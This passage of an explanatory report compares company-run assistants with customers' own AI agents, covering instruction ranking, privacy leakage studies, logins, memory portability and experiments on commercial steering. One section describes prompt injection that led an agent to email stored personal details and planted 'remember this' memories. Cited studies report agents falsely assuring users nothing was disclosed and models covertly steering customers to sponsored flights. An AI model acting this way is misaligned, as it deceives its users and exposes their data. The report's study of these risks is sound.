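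A harsher prompt might forbid the assistant to discuss refunds. The assistant could then avoid the subject, much as Acme's agent avoids rival shops. But a Claude-based assistant should at least tell her it can't help with refunds, so she knows to phone the airline. If the prompt instructed it to deny her a refund that the law guaranteed, the model maker's rules should override that instruction.

When the customer uses her own agent, the agent's provider ranks above her, as the airline did in its app. The airline can still put "offer a voucher first" in its booking tool's results, but the agent should treat this as information about what the airline would like, not as an instruction. The agent can mention the voucher if she might want one. Otherwise, it requests the refund straight away.

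| | In the airline's assistant | In the customer's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker's rules | Top rank; no rule on vouchers | Top rank; no rule on vouchers |
| Airline: "offer a voucher first" | System prompt, above the customer | Tool result, no authority |
| Agent provider's instructions | None | Above the customer |
| Customer: "refund my ticket" | Below the airline | Below the provider, above tool results |
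| What happens | Voucher offer, then a refund if she declines | Refund request, unless the provider's instructions differ |

The last cell depends on the provider. If the provider had a deal with the airline to promote vouchers, its instruction to promote them would outrank her request, just as the airline's did. In ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the root and system rules and sometimes acts as the developer too, so it can control all three levels above the customer. A legal duty of loyalty to the customer could limit what a provider writes at those levels.

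The airline can also work around its low rank. It can program its refund tool to withhold the refund until the customer has answered the voucher offer, and she can't change how the airline's server works by instructing her agent. Or it can write the voucher step into the tool's description. Under the 2025 Spec, a system or developer message lists the tools and their descriptions, so the airline's wording might carry more weight there than in a tool result, depending on how the provider's app presents it.

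If her agent raises the matter with the airline's assistant, each model applies its own ranking. The airline's assistant presumably treats her agent as the user, so it offers the voucher first. Her agent treats that offer as information, and can decline it and ask again without involving her.

Her agent might also remember that she accepted a voucher last year, but that shouldn't count against her request today. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, under the current Spec, a preference the model infers from context never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. The model also shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user tells it to.

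### Which settings the customer can change

Standing instructions are only some of the settings. The table shows who would normally control eight settings in a company's assistant, in an agent that a provider hosts, and in an agent that the customer runs on her own machine, though individual products differ.

| | Company's assistant | Provider's agent | Customer runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Company | Provider sets the menu, customer picks from it | Customer |
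| Memory | Company | Customer can switch it on or off; provider decides how it works | Customer |
| Tone | Company | Customer, within the provider's rules | Customer |
| Language | Company picks which to support | Customer, if the model knows the language | Same |
| Accessibility | Company, for its own screens | Provider for the app, customer for how the agent explains things | Customer, if she can manage the set-up |
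| Spending limits | Company's checkout rules | Customer, if the provider offers them | Customer |
| Approval steps | Company | Provider sets the minimum, customer may add more | Customer |
| Logging | Company | Provider; each company logs its own side | Customer; each company logs its own side |

OpenAI decides which models ChatGPT customers can choose on each plan, and it can withdraw them. GPT-5.6 Sol reached eligible paid plans in July 2026, and by late November OpenAI was planning to retire it from chats on 23 December, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a compilation of the company's announcements. OpenAI also adjusts the tone by plan. In October, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users and those on the Go plan, but left the main model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged.

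Customers have more say over tone than they used to. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules in the October revision so that style could adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model still shouldn't guess that users want it to argue from a particular perspective, but they can explicitly ask it to.

For spending and approvals, the 2025 Spec describes a written "scope of autonomy" that the agent and the user agree on before the agent starts work. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000, a 24-hour deadline, and the use of the user's saved travel account. Every scope also expires, and the agent must then stop until the user confirms a new one. Cornelißen describes an example from the current Spec in which an agent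 pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed.

More approval steps don't necessarily give the customer more control. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. A spending limit may protect the customer better than another approval step, particularly if the payment system enforces it rather than the model.

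Gmail's built-in Gemini, a company-hosted assistant, gave one customer much less to adjust. *Below the API Line*, an essay about who writes the prompts in everyday software, complains that Gemini's longer suggested replies are too formal, offer dates when the writer is busy, and promise things the writer never agreed to. It blames a system prompt that Google wrote for the "median user", which the writer can't see or change. The writer puts Slack's AI in the same category.

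The writer's alternative, built in about an hour, is an agent that reads the inbox and calendar, drafts replies in the writer's style, and saves them in Gmail's drafts folder. Its instructions are in a text file, so the writer can correct its tone by editing a line. The first version mixed up separate email threads, and the writer had to restructure the program to fix this. The agent has no tool for sending mail, so a bad draft can't go out unless the writer sends it. This is a firmer safeguard than an instruction not to send, which the model might not follow.

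The argument about the median user seems partly right. A company that writes one prompt for millions of people can't match everyone's style, but it could add settings for tone or length without letting customers edit the whole prompt. The supporting comparison is informal. The writer pasted the same threads into Claude and ChatGPT and got better replies in a try or two, which might be due as much to a better model or the writer's own prompting as to the absence of Google's instructions.

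### The case for company control

Some instructions only work if the customer can't change them. In OpenAI's example, a user tells a car dealer's assistant to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. No dealer could use an assistant that followed the user's order. Giving every customer's assistant the same instructions also means that two passengers on the same cancelled flight get the same offer, and that staff handling a complaint know which rules the assistant had.

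Control matters more where the advice is regulated or a mistake could injure someone. Releasebot reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began offering businesses healthcare configurations of its models, which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. A clinic can choose one, test it on difficult cases and decide when it should pass a patient to a nurse, but the clinic can't do this for every agent its patients might bring.

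Testing is easier when the model stays the same, and businesses can keep the same model for longer than ChatGPT's customers can. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, it left API access unchanged. An airline that had tested an assistant on GPT-5.5 could keep running it after ChatGPT's customers had lost access to the model.

Controlling the assistant has drawbacks for the company too. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when customers use their own agents, a platform spends less on computing and hosting and faces less liability, but it also learns less about how people use its service. Consistency is a poor reason to fix the tone or length of answers, because one customer's choice of tone or length doesn't affect anyone else's refund.

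### The case for customer control, including accessibility

A customer who deals with an airline, a bank and three shops through each company's assistant has to explain her preferences five times. Her own agent can apply one set of preferences everywhere. According to Shahidi and colleagues, this can go wrong because people can't fully state what they want and agents misread some of what they do state. They expect fewer problems with simple preferences, such as a home seller's trade-off between price and speed, than with complex ones, such as a buyer's dozens of wishes about schools, commutes and layout. A mistake in a shared profile can also affect her dealings with every company she uses.

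The case is strongest for people with disabilities, whose needs are often the same in every service. A blind customer may want her agent to describe a seat map in words, aisle seats first, and to read out the total before she approves a payment. Someone with dyslexia may want short sentences and only two options at a time. Someone with a tremor may prefer speech to small buttons. If an agent remembers these needs, the customer doesn't have to search each company's app for a setting that may not exist.

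She can use a provider's agent only if its app works with her screen reader, and an agent that runs on her own machine may be too hard to set up. If the airline's tool returns a seat map as a picture with no labels, the agent has to guess which seat is which, and the airline is in a better position to fix that. Companies therefore still need accessible services of their own. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required online shops and airlines' websites and apps to be accessible, with some exceptions.

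A ban on customers' agents can affect disabled customers differently from others. United's ban includes AI-enabled browsers. Most passengers can use the site themselves instead, but someone who relies on such a browser because she can't manage the site's forms might have to phone the airline or ask another person for help, unless United makes an exception.

Customers may also want control so they can inspect the instructions. Anyone can read OpenAI's Spec, and under the current version the model should give full and accurate answers when users ask how it used their context. But a model's account of its own behaviour is weaker evidence than the instructions themselves, and customers usually can't see a company's system prompt. Even the airline may not know everything its assistant has been told, because OpenAI can insert system messages that the businesses using its models don't see. A customer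 who runs her own agent can open the file and read the instructions she gave it.

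## Who holds the context, and what does each company learn about the customer?

An assistant needs information as well as instructions, and a firm whose computers handle that information can usually keep a copy. Suppose the customer's calendar lists her ten o'clock meeting as a job interview. To rebook her, the airline needs her booking and a rough idea of when she wants to fly. It doesn't need to know about the interview, but her choice of assistant determines whether it finds out and who else does.

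### What each firm learns from the cancelled flight

The table shows which of her data each firm can store under three arrangements. What a firm actually keeps depends on its contracts, its privacy settings and the law.

| Arrangement | Firm | Receives | Can store | Can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline's assistant | Airline | Her messages, booking, fare and loyalty record | The whole chat, alongside her account | How urgent the trip is, and whether she might take a voucher |
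| | Model maker | Her messages and any records the assistant looks up | Logs, within its contract with the airline | Much the same, from this one chat |
| Provider's agent | Airline | Her booking reference, the agent's searches and her final choice | Those requests, alongside her booking | That she has a deadline, and perhaps which agent she uses |
| | Agent provider | Her email, calendar, search results from every airline and her approval | The conversation, memories and a log of each action | That she is job-hunting, where, and what she will pay to get there |
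| | Model maker (often the same firm) | Whatever the provider's software passes to the model | Logs, within any contract with the provider | Anything those extracts show |
| Agent on her device | Airline | The same as from a provider's agent | The same | The same |
| | Agent provider | Her account details and perhaps usage reports | Those details and reports | How often she uses the agent |
| | Model maker | Nothing if the model runs on the device, otherwise whatever the agent uploads | Logs of the uploads | Anything the uploads show |

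Even a careful agent can reveal the customer's deadline. If it searches for flights that arrive before 9 a.m., the airline can work out that she can't wait until the afternoon, which would be useful for setting a price. The agent could reveal slightly less by requesting every morning flight and discarding the late ones itself, though this takes slightly more work.

An agent on her device may still send data to a larger model on a server. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* points out that the data leaving a phone can include other people's information, which might here include the interviewer's emails. Amazon processes every request to its Alexa+ assistant on its own servers.

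Agents that operate phone apps often upload screenshots, which show far more than the button the agent needs to press. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model maker could learn from such images by inserting the details of 50 invented people into screenshots from 16 apps and giving them to image-reading models. The models extracted private details up to 82.5 percent of the time and inferred facts about the person from scattered clues roughly 70 percent of the time. Model services may keep such images for 30 days by default in abuse-monitoring logs.

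When private details that the task didn't require were masked before the upload, the success of this profiling fell by up to 58 percent and the agents' performance fell by about 8 percent. Cen and colleagues planted the clues, so a real phone might reveal less. They measured what a model maker could do with the screenshots and have no evidence that any firm does it.

When a provider hosts the agent, the customer can usually view a page of saved memories, but the page may be incomplete. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) invented two people with 83 personal attributes each and mentioned these attributes in ordinary chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. Without being asked to remember anything, ChatGPT retained 81 percent of the attributes and Claude 31 percent. ChatGPT's memory page listed about 40 percent, and specific questions revealed another 31 percentage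 points. Claude's page showed as much as specific questions did, while Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none of the attributes. The sample of two invented people is small, but the services differed greatly.

### Depth with the airline, breadth with the provider

The airline's assistant may have ten years of a customer's flights, complaints, upgrades and refunds, but no record of what she buys elsewhere or why she is travelling. Her own agent can limit what the airline learns about her, but only by gathering her mail, calendar, payments and purchases in one place. This makes a break-in to her agent's account more serious than one to her airline account, because the intruder may learn almost everything about her and not just where she flies.

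How much an agent can hide from a company depends on what the customer is buying. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a law review article, describes an agent that buys a sensitive book through its own account, pays with a single-use virtual card and has the parcel sent to a locker. The shop can't connect the order to the customer, so it can't use her postcode to set the price or infer her race to steer her towards certain products. Mukherjee and Chang concede that a device fingerprint, payment data, a delivery address or a link between two visits could still connect the order to her. An airline has to know who is on the plane, so an agent could hide the customer's identity during the search but not when booking.

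Mukherjee and Chang worry mainly that anonymity also makes discrimination harder to prove. To win a discrimination case in the United States, a customer generally has to show that the shop treated her worse than someone comparable, or that a policy hurt a protected group. If the shop sees only anonymous agents, it has no records that could show either. Mukherjee and Chang add that the people most exposed to discrimination are the least able to afford such agents. The argument seems right about the shop's records, but the agent provider might still have the evidence, since it could know who each customer was and what price each one saw.

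In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) worry more about the provider. Targeted advertising nudges huge numbers of people slightly, and most of them ignore it. An agent that has handled someone's affairs for years would know that person "like a close friend", and they expect a company with its own interests to be able to use such an agent to manipulate its customer much more effectively. They offer no measurements to support this prediction. They propose agents that run on the customer's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where the provider can't collect the data. Providers that sell advertising have a clear reason not to build such agents.

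### How often agents disclose more than a task needs

An agent that holds all this information also has to judge what to pass on. Many researchers assess these judgments using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should follow the norms of the setting it came from. A patient's diagnosis can appropriately go to her doctor but not to a bank's loan officer, so an agent can't just sort facts into secret and public.

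*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and the programming site GitLab. Each task came with a chat or email thread that also contained private facts the agent didn't need. Agents leaked such facts in about 10 to 46 percent of tasks, depending on the model, and most often when they had to write something long, such as a Reddit post.

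A model's answers to questions about privacy can make it seem more careful than it is when carrying out tasks. GPT-4o mini did well on 89 percent of direct questions about whether to share a fact but leaked private information in 46 percent of tasks. Zharmagambetov and colleagues report an even wider gap, apparently because their comparison table lists task-success scores instead of privacy scores. With the privacy scores, the gap almost disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, and the Llama models do better in tasks than on the questions.

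Newer agents are not consistently better at withholding information they shouldn't disclose. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 of them on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague an update, in a workspace with messages, a calendar and a to-do list. On average, the agents disclosed something they shouldn't have in 67.9 percent of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 percent, though both completed most of the tasks.

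These averages are weak evidence about everyday use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for and kept scenarios in which other models leaked. Some of the leaks are also debatable. In one run, the user asked the agent to check the to-do list and message Nora "with the remaining", and the agent sent all 12 items, including the vet and the dry-cleaner. A human assistant might have done the same. The differences between models are more informative, since every model was tested on the same scenarios.

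Agents rarely disclose unrelated personal facts. *PiSAs* (2026), a study of systems that serve several users, measured how often agents passed on three kinds of inappropriate details. They shared 53.0 percent of those that looked relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision, 35.9 percent of private details attached to useful evidence, and 1.6 percent of plainly unrelated personal facts. So the customer's agent probably wouldn't tell the airline her blood type, but it might well mention the interview to explain why she needs the early flight.

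An agent can also disclose information through its clicks and other actions. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran shopping agents 1,080 times on the live Amazon and eBay sites, with prompts that mixed useful details with irrelevant ones, such as a divorce. In one set-up on Amazon, a GPT-4o agent revealed irrelevant details 905 times through actions and 182 times through typed text. The paper's headline claim that behaviour reveals five times as much as text comes from this result. On eBay, the same set-up revealed irrelevant details 28 times through actions and 58 times through text, so the ratio evidently depends on the site. The counts also include harmless details, such as a liking for Bluetooth.

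*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying one agent that deals with many companies. Its agents learned a private fact on one website and then did a task on another. They were instructed not to tell any site the user's personal details. In one scenario, an agent reads that the user belongs to a trade union and then registers her for a community event. It can register her through the union or choose "Continue without an organization", which works just as well. Agents that had read about the membership chose the union 90.3 percent of the time.

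Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents disclosed the secret in 61.1 percent of the sessions in which they held one. In about a third of those cases, they then assured the user that they had disclosed nothing. The second site always offered a button that matched the secret, which real sites often don't, so the disclosure rate is probably higher than in ordinary browsing. The false assurances are still worrying, because a customer who relies on her agent's report wouldn't know to check.

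Memory adds to the problem because each new task is another chance to misuse an old fact. CIMemories, a benchmark from 2025, gives a model an invented person's stored details and a series of tasks, such as writing to a landlord. Leading models wrongly disclosed up to 69 percent of the details, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). *It Takes Two* (2026) found that after 48 of these tasks, a small model had leaked about 26 percent of the details at least once. A new training method kept the share below 5 percent. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful could lead it to share memories where they didn't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

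The longer a customer's agent negotiates with the airline's assistant, the more chances it has to reveal private details. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) paired agents in 4,410 combinations of people and tasks, and found that leaks rose up to threefold when conversations went from one turn to six. Average leak rates were low, between roughly 1 and 5 percent of the details that should have stayed private. Models that shared more of what the task required also leaked more. The study tested only fairly small models with published weights, so the pattern may not hold for the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

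Telling agents to be discreet has had mixed results. When Roh and colleagues added a vague warning against using irrelevant information, the oversharing rate rose from 58.9 to 86.0 percent, though they tried this with only 13 invented shoppers. Goel and Gurevych had more success with a specific instruction. Before writing anything, the agent had to name the recipient and state what it would be appropriate for that person to know. In runs where agents attempted the task, leaks fell from 51.7 to 16.2 percent, and agents also included the required information more often. But this test covered only what agents write. In Shahriar and colleagues' study, an explicit instruction did little to stop agents from revealing facts through clicks.

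When Roh and colleagues removed irrelevant information before the agents started, the agents leaked less and completed up to 17.9 percentage points more of their tasks. However, the researchers had labelled the irrelevant facts in advance and checked the result by hand. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove private details from finished messages without such labels, and it deleted so much that the share of messages with all the required information fell from 63 to 23 percent. A good filter would evidently help, but none of these studies had an automatic one that worked well.

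### How hostile text turns an agent's access against its user

In most of these studies, nobody was trying to trick the agent. But an agent reads web pages, emails and tool results that may come from strangers, and strangers may have written some of it to give the agent orders, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model receives the customer's request and the stranger's text in the same stream. It is supposed to give the stranger's text no authority, but training doesn't guarantee this.

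To steal the customer's data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read private information, reads the attacker's text and can send information out. The airline's assistant may also read hostile text, but it can usually reach only the airline's records, and a well-designed one can reach only that customer's records. Her own agent can read her mail, visit unfamiliar sites and fill in forms. Browsers have long stopped one website from reading another's data, but they can't stop an agent from reading a fact on one site and typing it into the next.

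Agents can do more damage as they gain more ways to act. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that make changes, rather than just look things up, rose from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

Hostile text can also make an agent disclose what it remembers. Jarin and colleagues tested this with Gemini, which could send email. When given outside content crafted to extract stored personal details, Gemini emailed them to a third party in 31.9 percent of attempts. Across the attempts, 71 percent of the details leaked at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage. Text can also change what an agent remembers. When the researchers pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored 65 percent of the attributes, compared with 40 percent without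 them. A customer might paste in such a document just to get a summary.

Providers use several defences, none of them complete:

- The app can warn the customer or ask her to confirm an action. This works only if she reads the request before approving it.
- The provider can instruct the agent to use as little data as possible. *GapLeak* (2026) studied sites whose guidance misled agents into looking up sensitive information and handing it over. Such instructions reduced the leaks only partly, and the agents completed fewer tasks.
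- The provider can keep the data out of reach. In a design called AirGapAgent, one model selects the information that a task needs, and the model that deals with outsiders never sees the rest.

Keeping data out of reach looks like the most dependable of the three, because an agent can't disclose a file it can't open, however persuasive the text. It still depends on choosing the right information in advance, which proved difficult in the filtering experiments. It also makes a personal agent less convenient, since an agent that can't see the calendar won't notice the interview.

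### How the agent logs in

The damage also depends on how the agent gets into the customer's accounts. The crudest way is for her to type her airline password into the chat. The password then becomes part of the context, so it may end up in the provider's logs or memory, and hostile text could cause the agent to reveal it. The agent can also do anything she can do in the account, including changing the email address or closing it. She can't revoke one agent's access without changing the password everywhere she uses it.

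She could instead log in herself and then let the agent take over the browser. The agent never learns the password, but the airline's site treats it as her until the login expires, so it has much the same powers. The airline may also find it hard to tell which clicks were hers. Companies have already had disputes over credentials, which feature in Amazon's complaint about the agent Muse.

An access token, like the read-only one in the MCP example, is safer. The airline can let it expire after an hour or cancel it without affecting her password or her other agents. The agent's software can attach the token to requests without showing it to the model. However, this only works if the airline offers tokens.

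For sites without tokens, the provider can keep passwords in a vault, an encrypted store outside the model. When the model sends a login request, separate software checks the site's address, retrieves the password and fills it in. The software returns only whether the login worked, so the model has no password to leak. Checking the address also protects the customer from a fake airline site that the model might mistake for the real one.

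Neither a token nor a vault prevents misuse once the agent is logged in. An agent that has been tricked could still use a secure token to cancel her flight, if the token allows cancellations. Email needs particular care because many companies use it to send password-reset links and login codes. An agent that can read all her mail may therefore be able to get into accounts she never connected to it.

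### Taking memory to another assistant

The more an agent knows about a customer, the harder it is to replace. Kapoor and colleagues expect this to make a general-purpose agent harder to leave than any single website, because a new agent would have to learn years of preferences again. Company-hosted assistants create a smaller problem. A customer who changes airlines loses an assistant that knows her seat preferences and past complaints, but probably little else about her.

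She can move some of this herself by asking the old assistant to list what it remembers, correcting the list and pasting it into the new one. However, Jarin and colleagues' results suggest that such a list would leave out a lot. When they asked ChatGPT in general terms what it remembered, it disclosed 31 percent of the attributes, compared with 71 percent when they asked about each one. For Claude, the figures were 6 and 25 percent. An official export of her chats would contain more, but the new assistant would have to work out which of thousands of messages still matter.

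Under the right to data portability in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a customer can get the personal data she has provided to a company in a structured, machine-readable format. She can also have the company send it directly to another one where that is technically feasible. The right applies when a company processes her data automatically on the basis of her consent or a contract. Regulators interpret "provided" to include data the company has observed, such as her activity log, but not what it has inferred from that data. Her chats should therefore qualify, but a provider could argue that a memory such as "prefers to avoid early starts" is its own inference. She can still ask to see that memory under her separate right of access. The new provider doesn't have to accept any of the data she brings.

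The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. They must give a customer, and any firm she authorises, free, continuous, real-time access to the data she has provided or generated. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but the duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated.

Even a complete file doesn't transfer everything. The new agent needs fresh permission for each account because it can't use the old tokens. It may also interpret the same note differently because it runs on a different model. The airline keeps her loyalty status and its private judgements about her. An agent she runs herself is the easiest to move, since she can copy its memory files to another program, though she may have to reformat them.

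A customer who changes providers will probably want the old one to delete its copy of her information. Jarin and colleagues deleted everything they could from each service and then asked about the user's attributes again. ChatGPT still produced 27 percent of them in response to specific questions, Copilot 24 percent and Replika 13 percent, compared with under 1 percent for Claude and none for Gemini. The researchers had chosen unusual details to rule out lucky guesses, but they couldn't see where in the services the information had survived. They want regulators to judge deletion by whether an assistant can still use the information, which an outside auditor can test.

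## Which arrangement serves the customer better in experiments?

No published experiment appears to have compared a company's assistant with a customer's own agent on the same task. To test the cancelled flight example, researchers would need passengers whose preferences they knew, an airline's real assistant, agents from several providers, and a common way to score the flight each passenger ended up on.

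The existing evidence is indirect. Some experiments test what a model recommends when the business that deploys it earns a commission. Others have agents shop or haggle in simulated markets, where the agent's only job is to serve its user.

### Recommending flights for a commission

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as the assistant of a flight-booking company. In each trial of the main experiment, the model could recommend one of two flights. One cost almost twice as much as the other, but its airline paid the booking company a commission. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour airlines that paid commission, without ordering it to. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They chose the paying airlines at random, so a model's bias towards a particular brand couldn't explain the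 results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of customers whose occupations suggested they were richer and 49 percent of those whose occupations suggested they were poorer. When a customer had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21 percent of the time.

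In another test, the customer had already chosen a flight on an airline that paid no commission and asked the assistant to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88 percent of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. (For Claude Opus 4.5, the paper reports 28 to 50 percent in its text but 56 to 90 percent in its table.) The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when models brought up the sponsored flight, they did not mention the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever made the sponsored flight sound better than the one the customer wanted, yet it left out the sponsorship in about 98 percent of cases. GPT-4o graded the replies for tone and omissions, so the results on those two points include its mistakes.

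Wu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by telling each model to serve only the customer, serve only the company, or weigh their interests equally. Most models' recommendations shifted in the expected direction, which suggests that the same model will serve a customer better if its instructions favour her. However, many still fell well short of putting her first, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, recommended the sponsored flight more often when told to consider only the customer, often at rates above 90 percent. GPT-5.1 had recommended it only half the time without that instruction, and it isn't clear why the rate rose.

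The model worked for the booking company throughout and had only that company's list of flights, so this still isn't a test of a customer's own agent.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, also changed only the instructions, giving GPT-5 nano five invented shopping problems, once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. The sales version proposed a next step, such as a booking, in all five cases, and the assistant version did so in two. Each version clearly picked the right product in three cases. Tannenbaum works for a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. He says the pilot can't establish a general effect.

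OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since Wu and colleagues ran their tests. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and closely reproduced the original estimate for GPT-3.5. It then added a request from the customer, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long. The request removed the steering in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans, which Wu and colleagues had used as their example of a harmful product, 71 percent of the time.

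Customers of company-hosted assistants may therefore be able to undo some steering themselves by asking for a neutral comparison. But the business in these experiments only suggested that the model favour its sponsors. A firm order would rank above the customer's request, so asking might not work as well. Customers also have to suspect steering before they think of asking.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often real travel assistants behave like this. According to *TourMart* (2026), travel platforms measure whether a message leads to more bookings, but none publishes a measure of whether its assistant's recommendations suit the traveller. An assistant can raise bookings by the same amount whether it talks a traveller into a worse flight or finds her a better one.

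### How often people notice the persuasion

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people actually chose. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers in the United States each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the displayed books "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek V3.2.

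| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with orders to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. In the plain persuasion group, only 22.3 percent noticed any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books.

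Switching from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself. Instructing the model to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and the five models didn't differ significantly. The labels and the warning helped people spot the promotion, but sponsored choices fell only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, which could be due to chance. A rule that only requires a label might therefore do little for someone whose assistant is promoting the labelled product.

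The models rarely lied. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, which they described flatly or with more warnings. Conversations with more of this faint praise were more likely to end in the choice of a sponsored book. But the researchers didn't vary the tactics separately, so they can't be sure that the tactics caused the choices.

Whether the participants were worse off is less clear. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those the model had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After learning about the experiment, only about 5 percentage points fewer of them wanted to keep it. The sponsored books were chosen at random from a list of popular titles, so many were probably good choices. The same persuasion would do more obvious harm if it led people to buy flights at twice the price.

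The experiment bears on both arrangements, because an airline or an agent provider could give the order to persuade.

### What agents choose when they shop alone

An agent with no sponsor still has to choose from pages and lists that sellers and platforms have arranged. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to see how agents respond. It showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to buy one on behalf of a typical person after seeing a screenshot. For each of eight kinds of product, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

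They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard method in economics. It gives each product a score, *U*, by adding up the effects of its position, labels, price, ratings and reviews, along with a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product *j* is then

$$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{e^{U_1} + e^{U_2} + \dots + e^{U_8}}$$

With GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to a product's score and being in the first column added 1.122. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would therefore buy the one in the top left corner about 37 percent of the time and the one in the bottom right about 4 percent. An agent with no position bias would buy each one 12.5 percent of the time. The other two models also preferred the top row, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right.

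Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference to its position bias. The bias also remained when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of product data, so a customer's agent could show the same bias when it calls a company's search tool. Whoever ranks the results can influence the purchase even if the agent has no reason to favour anyone.

The agents responded sensibly to most other features, preferring lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. But when one product was only slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose a product with a slightly better rating in 28.7 percent of trials. The models were less likely to buy a product labelled "Sponsored" and more likely to buy one labelled "Overall Pick". The platform assigns the "Overall Pick"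 label, so it might steer agents by endorsing products even if its adverts deter them.

Sellers can adapt as well. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales. In a quarter of the experiments, a single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases without any change to the product itself.

All three models are now old, and updates can change the results a good deal. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), a later study of five models and 7,000 shopping sessions, compared agents with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more products than people did, and a low rank did less to reduce a product's chance of being inspected. But unlike people, the agents were least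 likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected their final choices mainly when they did little reasoning before answering.

So a well-configured agent may do better than the customer on position alone, but more reasoning doesn't protect against every kind of influence. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models from three providers on screens with nudges, design features such as preselected options that push people towards a choice. All the models were susceptible, and reasoning changed which nudges worked on them. Reasoning helped against preselected options mainly in the providers' flagship models. A customer whose plan gives her a smaller model might therefore be more likely to end up with an extra that a shop has preselected.

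An agent's tendency to avoid results labelled "Sponsored" also protects its user only if sellers use the label. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues checked 101,363 MCP servers that anyone could connect to (*Ads for Agents*, 2026). Only 0.57 percent showed evidence of advertising, so the problem is still rare. But of the 6,499 adverts they found in tool results, 9.3 percent had an explicit sponsored label, and almost two-thirds of the links hid where they led. The study couldn't cover servers that require a login, which would include an airline's tools for changing a booking.

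### Taking the first offer

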